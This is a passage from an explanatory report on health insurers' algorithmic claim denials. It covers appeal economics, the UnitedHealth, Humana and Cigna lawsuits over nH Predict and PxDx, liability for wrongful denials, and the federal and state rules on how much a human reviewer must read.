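Many people also don't know that they can appeal outside the insurer. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% weren't sure. Only one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance had filed a formal appeal.

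An employer plan's denial letter may omit the clinical reasoning, in which case the patient has to request it in writing before writing again to dispute the denial. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* alleges that naviHealth's staff refused to give patients their nH Predict reports, calling them proprietary. It also alleges that when patients won appeals, the company immediately asked for updated medical records, which allowed it to start the process again. If so, a successful appeal might give a patient only a few more days of coverage.

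Illness makes appealing harder. Miranda Yaver, who studies health policy at the University of Pittsburgh, told Connole that older people with cognitive decline may find it especially hard to appeal, and that the task can fall to relatives who are new to caregiving and already dealing with a family crisis. An insurer that relies on appeals to find its mistakes is therefore likely to miss those that affect the weakest patients.

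Whether a denial is appealed also depends on the patient's doctor. KFF found that in 2024, patients or their doctors appealed 19.9% of CVS's denials but only 1.6% of Kaiser's. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors may settle disagreements before a formal request, or may be less inclined to challenge the insurer.

### The cost of denying a $350 claim

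Cigna's estimate that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial makes it possible to work out roughly what it costs an insurer to refuse a valid bill. Let *a* be the share of denials that patients appeal, *r* the share of appeals they win, *c* the size of the claim and *h* the cost of handling an appeal. The expected cost of the denial is

*a* × (*r* × *c* + *h*)

Suppose an insurer denies a $350 blood test that it should cover. Assume that the appeal rate *a* is 5%, as at Cigna, that 80% of appeals succeed, and that each appeal costs $300 to handle. Only the 5% is a reported figure. The expected cost of the denial is then 0.05 × (80% of $350 + $300), or $29. The doctor's signature takes 1.2 seconds, which adds about seven cents at $200 an hour. Paying the bill would cost $350, so the insurer saves about $321 on average by denying it. Even if every appeal succeeded, the denial would cost only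 $32.50.

With these numbers, denying the valid claim costs the insurer more than paying it only if more than 60% of patients appeal. A penalty for each denial reversed on appeal could also make denying more expensive than paying, but at a 5% appeal rate it would have to be about $8,000, because insurers would pay it on only four of every 100 wrongful denials.

The calculation shows how little an insurer gains by checking claims. A review that costs a few hundred dollars would, at best, reveal that the insurer owes another $350. This doesn't show that Cigna set out to refuse valid claims. An insurer can't tell which claims are valid until somebody checks, and many PxDx denials may have been correct. The calculation also omits the customers an insurer may lose when its denials annoy people, a risk Cigna mentioned in its own planning.

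Higher appeal rates help less than one might expect when care is expensive. If an insurer refuses a valid $16,000 nursing stay, 18% of patients appeal and 95% of those appeals succeed, the insurer's expected cost is about $2,800. Some of the remaining $13,200 will go toward care at home, but the insurer still saves a lot.

### Predicting who will appeal

Denials cost an insurer more when patients contest them, so an insurer would benefit from predicting which ones they will contest. A UnitedHealthcare working group considered using machine learning to flag such cases. According to emails that the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained, the group noted "a high level of appeals and appeal overturn rates" in post-acute care and asked what reviewers could do "to change the outcome of the appeal".

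That last phrase could mean that reviewers would approve the request at the start, in line with the group's stated aim of making the correct decision early, or that they would build a denial that could survive an appeal. The group discussed a harmless cause of appeals. About 15% of naviHealth's requests arrived through an older portal without its checklist, and those requests were more likely to need follow-up. In the emails, the group left the question of flagging cases for later, and the emails don't show that the company built the tool.

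An accurate version of such a tool could make an insurer's statistics look better without helping most patients. Suppose patients would appeal 18 of every 100 wrongful denials. If the software finds 15 of those 18 and the insurer approves them immediately, 85 wrongful denials remain and patients appeal three. The 82 patients who would never have appealed are still denied, but a regulator who tracked only appeals would see a great improvement, because the appeal rate would fall from 18% to under 4% and reversals would almost disappear.

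CVS planned a milder model, one that would predict the volume of appeals. It listed the model as a "top priority" in March 2020 but never put it into use. Such a forecast can help a company decide how many staff to hire without identifying which patients will appeal.

Insurers can also reduce reversals by writing stronger denials. In 2019 Humana changed the templates its reviewers used for post-acute decisions, and a lead medical director wanted similar changes elsewhere to improve the company's ability "to uphold a denial on appeal". Clearer reasons can help a patient understand the decision, but they can also make a bad decision harder to reverse. The overturn rate then falls even though the error rate hasn't changed.

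### Appeals written by AI

Patients and clinics can now use language models too. KFF notes that developers are promoting tools that predict whether an insurer will pay and help people appeal when it doesn't, although consumer groups, insurers and providers have raised concerns about accuracy and privacy. A model can turn a denial letter and a medical record into a plausible appeal within minutes. Patients could also learn from it that external review exists, which many evidently don't know. Someone still has to think of appealing, and the patient has to obtain the records and check that the appeal is accurate.

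Appeal letters written with AI would raise the insurer's cost of denying small claims, but perhaps not enough to make paying them cheaper. If AI raised the appeal rate on the $350 blood test from 5% to 20%, the expected cost of denying it would rise from $29 to $116, still a third of the cost of paying. If the insurer also used AI to handle appeals for $20 instead of $300, the expected cost would fall to $60. For small bills, AI would therefore mostly help the individuals who use it.

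A large increase in appeals could also overwhelm the people who decide them. If Medicare Advantage patients appealed twice as many denials as in 2024, insurers would have to decide about 470,000 more cases a year. At half an hour each, that would take roughly 120 full-time doctors, whom the industry could easily afford to hire. But if an insurer didn't hire enough doctors, its review of appeals would become a formality, like its first review.

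Easier appeals would probably also lower the overturn rate, because people with weak cases would join those with strong ones. An insurer could present the lower rate as proof that its denials had improved. It would help if insurers explained each reversal, as Yaver suggested to Connole, because outsiders could then tell whether the original denial was a mistake or was reversed because of a corrected billing code or a change in the patient's condition.

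### Harm to patients and households

A denial can do harm even if the insurer later reverses it. KFF reports that in the June 2024 data, an initial refusal delayed post-acute care by five to six days on average. Most of these patients wait in a hospital bed, and many Medicare Advantage members owe a daily charge for the stay.

*OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, an American Medical Association (AMA) article by Henry, quotes the inspector general as saying that patients who wait longer for a rehabilitation facility after a brain injury tend to recover less function and need more care later. Extra days in a hospital also raise the risk of infections and falls. The link between longer waits and poorer recovery is an association, and complications may cause both.

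In one case from the 2022 file review, a woman with endometrial cancer waited five weeks for a CT scan because her insurer first refused it. Her doctor appealed with more information and the insurer reversed its decision, but the review's physicians found that the original request had already justified the scan, which was needed to assess the stage of the cancer and choose a treatment.

In the AMA's latest survey, 95% of doctors said that prior authorization delays care, and 26% said it had led to a serious adverse event for one of their patients, such as hospitalization, disability or death. The survey is decent evidence that serious harm happens, but it is a poor guide to how often, because the 26% is a share of doctors rather than patients. A doctor who has treated thousands of people needs only one such case to answer yes. The AMA also campaigns against prior authorization, and the doctors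 judged for themselves what had caused the harm.

No comparable figures exist for the harm that denials prevent. Some denials spare patients a useless procedure or a week in a facility where they might catch an infection. The $5.7 billion estimate for rehabilitation suggests that unnecessary care is common enough to matter.

Denials affect households' finances as well as their health. In a January 2026 KFF poll, a third of insured adults said that in the past two years an insurer had refused to cover care or medication their doctor prescribed. Fierce Healthcare's *KFF: Plans on Healthcare.gov denied 20% of claims in 2023* reports that in a 2023 KFF poll, 39% of those surveyed said denied claims had contributed to their trouble paying medical bills. These polls measure the burden of denials in general, because a valid denial strains a family's budget as much as a wrongful one.

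## Who can be held liable for a wrongful denial?

In the United States, the type of insurance largely determines which law applies to a wrongful denial and how much a successful claimant can recover. A homeowner and a hospital patient can therefore suffer the same kind of wrongful denial but have very different rights in court.

| Type of insurance | Main law | What a successful claimant can usually recover |
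| --- | --- | --- |
| Home, car, or individually bought health insurance | State contract and bad-faith law | The unpaid claim, compensation for resulting harm, sometimes punitive damages |
| Health plan from a private employer | The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) | The unpaid benefit, sometimes legal fees, and certain court orders |
| Medicare Advantage | Medicare's appeals process, with little room for state law | The unpaid benefit, and possibly damages for a broken contract |

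### Bad faith

An insurance policy is a contract, so a policyholder can sue an insurer that refuses a valid claim. Contract law alone gives an insurer little reason to be careful, because losing usually means paying roughly what it already owed. So most states also let policyholders sue for bad faith, which generally means that the insurer had no reasonable basis for the denial and knew this or didn't care. Suppose an insurer refuses a valid $20,000 roof claim without inspecting the roof, and the family can't afford the repair. If rain then does another $30,000 of damage, a bad-faith suit can recover both amounts, and a jury may add punitive damages.

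The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth argues in National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) that an erroneous and unreasonable denial based on AI output, with little or no human review, might be evidence of bad faith. The firm cites no verdict based on this argument. If the denial was correct, unreliable software would usually not be enough to show bad faith.

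### Employer plans and ERISA

ERISA, a 1974 federal law passed mainly to protect pensions, also governs most health plans that private employers offer. It overrides most state-law suits over benefits under these plans, including suits for bad faith. If a plan wrongly refuses a $1,000 scan and the patient's cancer spreads in the meantime, the patient can generally recover the $1,000 but no damages for the harm caused by the cancer's spread.

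The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004). One of the patients, Ruby Calad, had surgery, and her doctor recommended a longer hospital stay. A Cigna nurse decided that she didn't meet the plan's criteria. Calad went home, developed complications and had to return. She sued Cigna under Texas law, and the justices unanimously held that ERISA barred the suit. They noted that she could have paid for the extra days herself and sought reimbursement, or asked a court for an emergency order, neither of which is easy for someone who has just had surgery.

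Many plans also give their administrator discretion to interpret the terms, and courts then overturn a denial only if it was unreasonable. If nobody read the file, patients have a good argument against this deference, because the administrator never exercised its discretion.

ERISA imposes its strictest duties on fiduciaries, the people and companies with discretion over a plan. Large employers often pay claims from their own funds and hire an insurer to decide them, which makes the insurer a fiduciary for those decisions. The employer must still choose the insurer carefully and monitor it. An employer could be liable if it knew its administrator was denying claims without reading them and did nothing. However, the California suit over Cigna's PxDx system names no employer as a defendant.

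### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man with a Medicare Advantage plan, fractured his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, his family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. His estate sued in November 2023, and by April 2024 the case had nine plaintiffs. They accuse UnitedHealth Group, UnitedHealthcare and naviHealth of using nH Predict instead of doctors to decide coverage.

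UnitedHealth has always said that doctors make its coverage decisions. In 2024 it also told the court that it didn't use the nH Predict software at all. By 2026 it had narrowed its position, arguing that it hadn't used the software before July 2019 and that the software didn't make coverage decisions.

The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs hadn't finished their appeals and that federal Medicare law overrode their state-law claims. Judge John Tunheim's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), issued in Minnesota on February 13, rejected the first argument and accepted most of the second.

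Anyone disputing a Medicare benefit normally has to finish the appeals process before going to court. For these patients, the process had four levels: an independent Quality Improvement Organization, a second review by the same organization, an administrative law judge, and the Medicare Appeals Council. None of the plaintiffs had completed all four.

Judge Tunheim excused the plaintiffs from appealing further before suing. Courts making this decision consider whether the suit is separate from the claim for benefits, whether waiting would cause irreparable harm, and whether further appeals would be futile. He found that the suit wasn't separate, but that irreparable harm and futility were sufficient reasons to excuse them. Some patients who had to go without care had allegedly got worse or died, and a later payment can't repair that harm.

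The futility finding rested on the plaintiffs' allegations that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that got near the last level of appeal, which ended those appeals before a court could review them. If both allegations are true, almost no patient could finish the appeals process. Tunheim had to assume they were true at that stage, and UnitedHealth can still contest them.

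UnitedHealth also argued that the plaintiffs should have sued the federal health secretary, since the company was running a government program. Tunheim rejected that too, because patients can sue private companies that act on the government's behalf.

The plaintiffs did much worse on preemption, the rule that federal law displaces state law. Since 2003, Medicare's standards for private plans have overridden "any State law or regulation" apart from laws on licensing and solvency. Judge Tunheim permanently dismissed five of the seven claims: unjust enrichment, bad faith, and claims under Oregon, Minnesota and California statutes. He would have had to decide what UnitedHealth owed or whether its decision process was reasonable, and Medicare's rules already cover both.

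Two claims survived, for breach of contract and for breach of the implied duty to carry out a contract in good faith.

### Why the plaintiffs rely on the insurer's promise

UnitedHealthcare's plan documents state that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care, and they don't mention AI. Tunheim reasoned that he could compare this promise with the company's conduct without applying any state standard for how insurers should behave, so federal Medicare law didn't preempt the contract claims. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, concluded that the ruling lets other plaintiffs avoid preemption if they challenge only whether an insurer's use of AI matches its contract.

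Under this theory, a patient could win even if the denial was medically correct, because the company would have broken its promise about who decides. But if a doctor made the decision, someone whose denial was plainly wrong could lose. The promise also allows "staff" to decide, which helps UnitedHealth because naviHealth's case managers were mostly therapists and nurses.

UnitedHealth asked Tunheim to reconsider. In its *Letter from Defendants* (2025), it argued that because the promise closely follows a Medicare regulation, enforcing the promise means regulating the same subject as Medicare. The argument is serious because if patients can sue over a federal rule whenever an insurer's plan documents repeat it, the preemption clause protects insurers much less than Congress seems to have intended. The plaintiffs can reply that a company should have to keep a promise it puts in a contract,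 wherever the wording came from. Tunheim refused to reconsider, but he limited the contract claims to breaches of the plan documents. An appeals court may eventually rule differently.

### What UnitedHealth had to hand over

In August 2025 UnitedHealth proposed splitting the exchange of evidence into stages. The first stage would cover only whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' nursing home cases, and the company would then ask for judgment in its favor. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins rejected the proposal, so the plaintiffs could seek evidence about everyone they hope to represent.

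The two sides went on fighting over what that meant. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), which Elkins issued on March 9, went through the plaintiffs' requests one by one:

| Subject | Ordered | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Post-acute policies and training | Documents on nursing facility claims from 2017 onward, and all analysis of nH Predict | Material on rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, and a broad request about accepted medical standards |
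| How nH Predict was built | Its goals, design, approval and use, and the names of those involved | Source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and projected savings | Company-wide value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Government inquiries into AI or nH Predict in post-acute claims | Internal inquiries into other algorithms and AI tools |
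| Staff incentives | Evaluations, pay and discipline of post-acute care coordinators and medical directors | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | The AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict and its members' names | Nothing |
| People behind the denials | Names and contact details of those who decided to end coverage for 300 patients, and of staff who trained others to use nH Predict | The same details for every patient |

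Care in rehabilitation and long-term hospitals was excluded because the company stated in a declaration that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for those hospitals, and the plaintiffs had no evidence that naviHealth does. These are the two kinds of care that the largest insurers deny most often.

Without the source code and data, the plaintiffs can't easily test how accurate nH Predict is, so the lawsuit may never establish its error rate. This follows from the contract theory, under which the forecast's accuracy matters less than whether it replaced a clinician's decision. The personnel records are more useful on that question because they could show whether naviHealth disciplined employees for departing from the forecast. So far, the evidence that it did comes largely from former employees.

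UnitedHealth had 21 days to comply and got an extension to April 29. By early April it had reviewed more than 40,000 documents and produced over 60,000 pages (Hilton, 2026, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*).

### Premiums as a measure of harm

The *Lokken* plaintiffs want to represent Medicare Advantage members nationwide. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave them until September 14 to submit expert evidence for a class in its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). The *Scheduling Order* (2026) of September 1 extended that deadline to October 14, so the plaintiffs are still preparing their argument for a class.

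*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) mainly measures harm by the "price premium", the extra amount that members allegedly paid for a plan in which they believed clinicians made the decisions. As an alternative, it proposes compensation for the broken promises themselves. An overcharge suits a class action because an expert can estimate it from prices without reviewing individual medical files. But it would give each member only a small amount, while the families in the named cases alone paid around $220,000 for care, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. Many Medicare Advantage members also pay their insurer no premium, which makes an overcharge harder to show.

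UnitedHealth responded with the filed-rate doctrine, which stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs objected that the company had raised this defense more than a year late, but Elkins allowed it at the September hearing. Whether the defense succeeds may depend on what UnitedHealth told Medicare about nH Predict when it submitted its prices, because the plaintiffs cite a 2023 ruling, also by Tunheim, that the doctrine didn't bar claims over a practice the insurer hadn't disclosed to the regulator.

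Some plaintiffs have died during the case. The February 2025 ruling listed three plaintiffs under their own names, but UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) lists their estates instead.

### The Humana case

naviHealth also served Humana, the second-largest Medicare Advantage insurer. Patients sued Humana in Kentucky in December 2023, in *Barrows v. Humana*, over its alleged use of nH Predict, and the case was still going in October 2026.

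Humana disputes the part of *Lokken* that excused the plaintiffs from finishing their appeals. Its *Defendants Response to Plaintiffs Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025) argues that an appeal is futile only if the patient has no reasonable prospect of any relief. The Kentucky plaintiffs had won some of their appeals, so in Humana's view the process worked.

Tunheim drew the opposite conclusion from patients' successful appeals in Minnesota, because UnitedHealth allegedly followed them with new denials. A patient who wins five more days of care and gets another denial on the sixth has obtained some relief, as Humana says, but is no closer to a final decision that a court can review. Humana's argument is stronger for a patient who won once and then got all the care in dispute. Humana also argues that hardship from delay can't justify skipping appeals, because the Supreme Court has said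 Congress accepted some individual hardship when it required appeals. The Minnesota ruling doesn't bind the Kentucky court, which sits in a different federal circuit.

### *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley sued Cigna in California in July 2023 over PxDx, the system behind its batch denials. Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that Smiley left the case that year. Others joined, and by 2024 the case had six plaintiffs.

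The patients suing Cigna first had to show that its PxDx system had processed their insurance claims. Cigna said that it tells the patient and doctor whenever it uses PxDx, and one of its doctors swore that the system hadn't processed the claims of Kisting-Leung and two other plaintiffs. On March 31, 2025, Judge Dale Drozd ruled that those three couldn't sue over PxDx because they had no evidence to the contrary, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* (2025). InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reported that Drozd also rejected some of the legal claims because they were filed too late.

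The *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025) lists the claims that Samantha Dababneh, Randall Rentsch and Abdulhussein Abbas could still pursue against Cigna. All three could allege that Cigna breached its fiduciary duty under ERISA by denying insurance claims without a physician's individual review. A second ERISA claim failed. Dababneh and Abbas could also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, because ERISA has an exception for some state insurance laws.

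The suit is not over, even though Georgetown Law's list of filings in the case shows an "order of dismissal" on August 13, 2026. The *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), filed the day before, removed only Abbas and left the other two plaintiffs' claims as they were. His departure leaves Dababneh as the only plaintiff for the California claim.

Less than two weeks later, the parties filed their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which proposed October 29 as the date for the plaintiffs to request class certification. On October 30, Cigna members asked a California federal court to certify a class of 3 million people in a suit over an automated denial tool, Hoff (2026) reported. The court, subject and date match, so this is almost certainly *Kisting-Leung*, which is still named after a woman whose PxDx claim failed. Under the proposed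 schedule, Cigna's opposition is due in January 2027 and the plaintiffs' reply in March.

A class action in Connecticut, *Snyder v. Cigna*, also concerns PxDx. Its plaintiffs share evidence with those in the California case, and Cigna's witnesses testify once for both. By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages in the California case. It had already won another PxDx suit, largely because the plaintiff had sued too late and was no longer in the plan. He also eventually conceded that PxDx hadn't handled his claims.

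### Why 3 million people may have to sue alone

The members told the court that a class action is the only realistic way to handle the case, and they are surely right about cost. Cigna's estimate for the nerve test implied savings of about $135 per denial. At that value, 3 million denials would total roughly $405 million, but each member would have less at stake than the roughly $400 it costs to file a federal lawsuit.

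A judge can normally approve a class action for damages only if the questions the members share outweigh those that differ between them. The full Sixth Circuit appeals court applied this rule strictly in April 2026, in a case about totaled cars. Owners of 90,000 used vehicles said State Farm had miscalculated their cars' "actual cash value", and a lower court thought it could estimate each owner's loss with a simple method. The appeals court undid the class by 10 votes to 7 because the estimate would have taken away State Farm's right to show that it had paid particular owners a fair price, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Wins Bid to Decertify Totaled Car Value Class Action* (2026).

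Medical necessity varies from patient to patient. Cigna can argue that some members didn't need their tests, so the court would have to examine every file. The plaintiffs' best reply is that Cigna failed to review the claims properly, and that if a doctor spent 1.2 seconds on each one, this failure was the same for every member, whatever their medical history.

The reply helps more with proving the wrong than with deciding who should be paid. Suppose 13% of the 3 million denials were mistaken, the rate that federal reviewers found for Medicare Advantage authorizations in 2019. Cigna would owe payment to 390,000 people, but nobody could identify them without opening the files. The difficulty of reviewing those files would benefit an insurer that never read them.

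A court could avoid some of this by ordering the insurer to review the claims again properly. But in *Wit v. United Behavioral Health* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the California court, overturned an order to reprocess about 67,000 mental health claims, partly because not every member had shown that they might be entitled to benefits under the right criteria.

The Sixth Circuit's decision binds the Kentucky court hearing the Humana case, but not the courts in California, Connecticut or Minnesota. The totaled-car owners also complained about how much State Farm paid, while the *Lokken* plaintiffs complain about who made the decision. Their contract theory therefore helps them again, because UnitedHealthcare made the same promise to many members. UnitedHealth can still try to show that a doctor did read a particular patient's file.

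Other health insurance cases suggest how hard this will be. In 2023 a federal judge in Connecticut, the same district as *Snyder*, refused to certify a nationwide class against Cigna over the prices of medical equipment (Mealey's, *Connecticut Federal Judge Denies Class Certification In ERISA Suit Against Cigna*, 2023). The judge reasoned that some employers' plans might allow Cigna's conduct while others might forbid it (Becker's, *Cigna beats class-action bid alleging it overcharged for medical equipment*).

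In March 2026, a judge in the Minnesota court hearing *Lokken* refused to let two UnitedHealth customers represent thousands of others in a suit over coverage of HIV prevention (Brill, 2026, *UnitedHealth Customers Denied Class Cert. In PrEP Suit*). What appears to be the same case ended by agreement that August (Mealey's, 2026, *Stipulation Ends ERISA Suit Over PrEP Treatment Costs After Class Cert Denial*). A New Jersey judge also refused to certify a class in a suit accusing UnitedHealthcare of systematically denying breast reconstruction after mastectomies (Baranauckas, 2026, *Breast Surgery Patients Want ERISA Class Cert. Rethink*). The *Lokken* and Cigna plaintiffs could also be refused a class, but these rulings don't predict that outcome because none of the suits was about a machine making the decision.

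### Software vendors

A patient usually can't sue an insurer's software vendor for breach of contract, the most promising claim in *Lokken*, because the patient has no contract with the vendor. naviHealth is a defendant in that case, but it differs from an ordinary vendor because UnitedHealth owns it and naviHealth's staff took part in the decisions. The patients who sued over Humana's alleged use of the same software sued Humana rather than naviHealth.

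A contractor that makes the final decision on claims for an employer plan can be an ERISA fiduciary, with the duties that go with it. A company that only sells the insurer a score generally can't be one, even if the insurer follows the score nearly every time. Vendors therefore have a legal reason to leave the final decision to the insurer's employees, however little they contribute.

A patient could in theory sue a vendor for negligence, but would have to show that the vendor owed a duty to someone it had never dealt with, and that its software caused the denial even though a person signed it. The contractors behind Michigan's false fraud findings settled, so later plaintiffs have no verdict to rely on, and State Farm's suppliers aren't defendants in *Huskey*. An insurer may be able to recover its own losses from a vendor if their contract allows it, but that wouldn't compensate the patient.

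In *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools* (2025), Georgia Tech researcher Mansi and her colleague Riedl support proposals to make AI developers, administrators and doctors share liability when a tool harms a patient. Shared liability could make developers more careful about how insurers use their products. It could also let each party blame the others, so a patient would need a simple way to recover the full amount from one of them.

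### The doctor or adjuster who signs

A malpractice suit normally requires a doctor-patient relationship, and courts have often found none between a patient and an insurer's medical director. For employer plans, ERISA can block the suit as well. Adjusters have similar protection in some states. Washington's supreme court ruled in 2019 that policyholders can't sue an insurer's own adjuster for bad faith.

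The more direct way to hold an individual doctor accountable is through the doctor's medical license. In the early 1990s John Murphy, the medical director of Blue Cross Blue Shield of Arizona, refused to authorize a gallbladder operation. The surgeon operated anyway and complained to the state medical board, which sent Murphy a letter of concern. Murphy argued that the board had no power over insurance decisions. An Arizona appeals court disagreed in 1997, holding that he had made a medical decision. The letter was a warning, not formal discipline, and states differ on whether a medical director's denial counts as practicing medicine.

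Mansi and Riedl examined 31 US legal cases and reported harms involving AI in health care and found no claim against a physician for a decision made with an AI tool. The list contains slightly fewer than 31 distinct cases because *Lokken* and *Kisting-Leung* each appear twice. More importantly, the study relied on databases of lawsuits and news reports, which aren't a record of medical-board discipline, so it can't show whether any board has sanctioned a doctor for signing automated denials.

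### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who protects an automated system by absorbing the blame when it fails, even though that person had little control over it. For example, in 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

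The patients in the Cigna, UnitedHealth and Humana suits are suing the companies, even though medical directors seem easy to blame. The directors' names are on the denials, but others chose the software, the workload and the targets. A former Aetna medical director testified in 2016 that he never looked at patients' records and relied on nurses' summaries. When CNN reported the testimony in 2018, California's insurance commissioner also focused on the company, opening an investigation into Aetna.

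Plaintiffs sue the insurer rather than the doctor partly because an insurer can pay a judgment that a doctor can't. The larger reason is legal, since the insurer made the promise at issue in *Lokken* and holds the fiduciary duties at issue in *Kisting-Leung*.

Elish's idea of a crumple zone fits better as a description of how the signature protects the insurer. When someone asks who denied the care, the company can point to a doctor, which helps it in court even if nobody ever punishes the doctor. The person in these cases who most clearly suffered was Amber Lynch, but by her account naviHealth fired her over performance goals, not because anyone blamed her for a wrongful denial.

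Doctors could be at greater personal risk as the cases proceed. UnitedHealth has to identify the medical directors and coordinators involved in 300 patients' denials, and lawyers may question them under oath. A doctor who testifies to having no time to read the files would hurt the insurer, but would also be admitting to conduct that a medical board might investigate.

### What no court has decided

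No ruling in these cases has determined whether nH Predict or PxDx wrongly denied anyone care, or whether an insurer breaks the law when a doctor signs a denial unread. The answer in *Lokken* may depend on what it means for physicians to "make decisions". If signing is enough, a review lasting a second or two is sufficient. If the doctor has to read the file, computer records showing who opened which pages could settle many cases. If the doctor must also be free to disagree with the forecast, naviHealth's 1% target becomes important evidence, even for files that a doctor read carefully.

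The Cigna case raises the same problem under ERISA. Cigna could argue that its doctors approved the list of codes in advance and so exercised their medical judgement once, for everybody. The plaintiffs say that the law and the plans require a judgement about each patient. Drozd has let them try to prove it, and the trial is currently scheduled for November 30, 2027, more than four years after Kisting-Leung sued.

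## What do regulators require of the human reviewer?

Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each PxDx denial. Whether a doctor may lawfully sign a denial that quickly depends on the kind of insurance, the state and the wording of the rule. None of the main American rules sets a minimum time. Some require only that a person take part in the decision, while others specify what that person must read.

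### The Medicare Advantage rule

Medicare Advantage has the most detailed federal rule. CMS issued it in April 2023, and it has applied to coverage since January 1, 2024, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2024). One change was to the reviewer's qualifications. The Code of Federal Regulations previously required a physician or other professional with "sufficient medical and other expertise". The new rule, which Intellicure reprints on its website, requires expertise in the field of medicine appropriate to the requested service.

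The rule also requires a plan to consider several things when it judges medical necessity, including Medicare's coverage criteria, the patient's medical history, the treating doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes.

In February 2024 CMS sent the plans written answers to common questions, including some about algorithms. According to the passage JD Supra quotes, a plan may use software to "assist" its coverage decisions but must make sure the software follows the rules that apply to any other coverage decision. CMS's examples closely match the complaints about nH Predict. A plan breaks the rule if its algorithm relies on a large data set instead of the patient's own history and notes. Software may predict how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility, but the plan can't stop paying based on the prediction alone, and it must reassess the patient before it sends the termination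 notice.

McDermott Will & Schulte's *CMS Releases Guidance on Coverage Criteria, Utilization Management and Use of AI* (2024) explains that the same guidance covers insurers' internal coverage criteria. Plans have to publish their own criteria, so they can't build secret ones into an algorithm. Manatt's *CMS Weighs in on the Use of Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence* concludes that plans can use AI as a tool but "cannot fully delegate" coverage decisions to it. That wording doesn't specify how much of the work they can delegate.

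Signing batches of medical denials that nobody has read would clearly break this rule, because the plan would have considered nothing on the list. The rule is harder to apply when a nurse reads a file for 20 minutes and recommends a denial, and a doctor then signs it in one second. The duty to consider the notes falls on the plan as a whole, so the plan can argue that the nurse fulfilled that duty. The rule also accepts health professionals other than physicians, so the nurse's reading might count as the required review if the nurse has the right license and expertise. If the nurse doesn't, the doctor has to do the review, because the requirement would be pointless if a signature alone were enough.

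### What state laws demand

California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, requires the person who makes the decision to review the case personally. Software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent professional may do so, by reviewing and considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. A doctor can't do that in one second, and a nurse's review doesn't meet the requirement unless the nurse is also the qualified person making the decision.

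SB 1120 applies to algorithms and "other software tools" as well as AI, so an insurer can't avoid the law by showing that its program is only a list of codes. It also applies to reviews after treatment. Insurers can't let these tools rely solely on group data, a restriction that would affect a length-of-stay forecast based only on data from similar patients.

At least eight states now have laws of this general kind. Mondaq describes laws in seven of them (Arizona, California, Illinois, Indiana, Maryland, Nebraska and Nevada), and Texas passed one in 2025. They differ a great deal in what they ask of the reviewer:

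| Demand | Examples | Would a one-second signature comply? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software can't be the sole basis for a denial | Maryland, Nebraska | Arguably |
| Software can't make a denial, even in part | Texas | Only if a recommendation doesn't count as part of the decision |
| A medical director reviews each denial individually and uses independent judgement | Arizona | Very unlikely |
| A person considers the patient's own record | California; Indiana, for reduced payments | No |
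| The insurer discloses that it uses AI | Nebraska | Not addressed |
| Regulators can inspect the software | California, Texas | Not addressed, but an inspection might expose it |

The laws in the first row are the easiest to satisfy. If software recommends 10,000 denials and a doctor signs them all, the insurer will say that the decisions didn't rest solely on software because the doctor made them. A patient could reply that they did rest solely on software, because the doctor knew nothing about any of the 10,000 people. The word "solely" allows both readings, and the insurer's reading makes the law nearly worthless.

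Arizona's wording avoids the problem by barring medical directors from relying solely on recommendations from "any other source", which includes nurses as well as software. The former Aetna medical director who relied on nurses' summaries would have had trouble meeting that standard.

In March 2026, Indiana passed a narrow law on downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one on the bill. Under the law, an automated system can't downcode a claim on grounds of medical necessity unless a person has reviewed the patient's medical record.

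Disclosure rules help patients less. A notice that an insurer uses AI doesn't show whether the doctor read the file, and patients could already reasonably assume that most large insurers use it somewhere. Rules on testing the software are more useful. Maryland requires insurers to review their tools' performance at least quarterly. However, an insurer that measures performance against its own past denials, as CVS did, could pass the review while repeating old mistakes.

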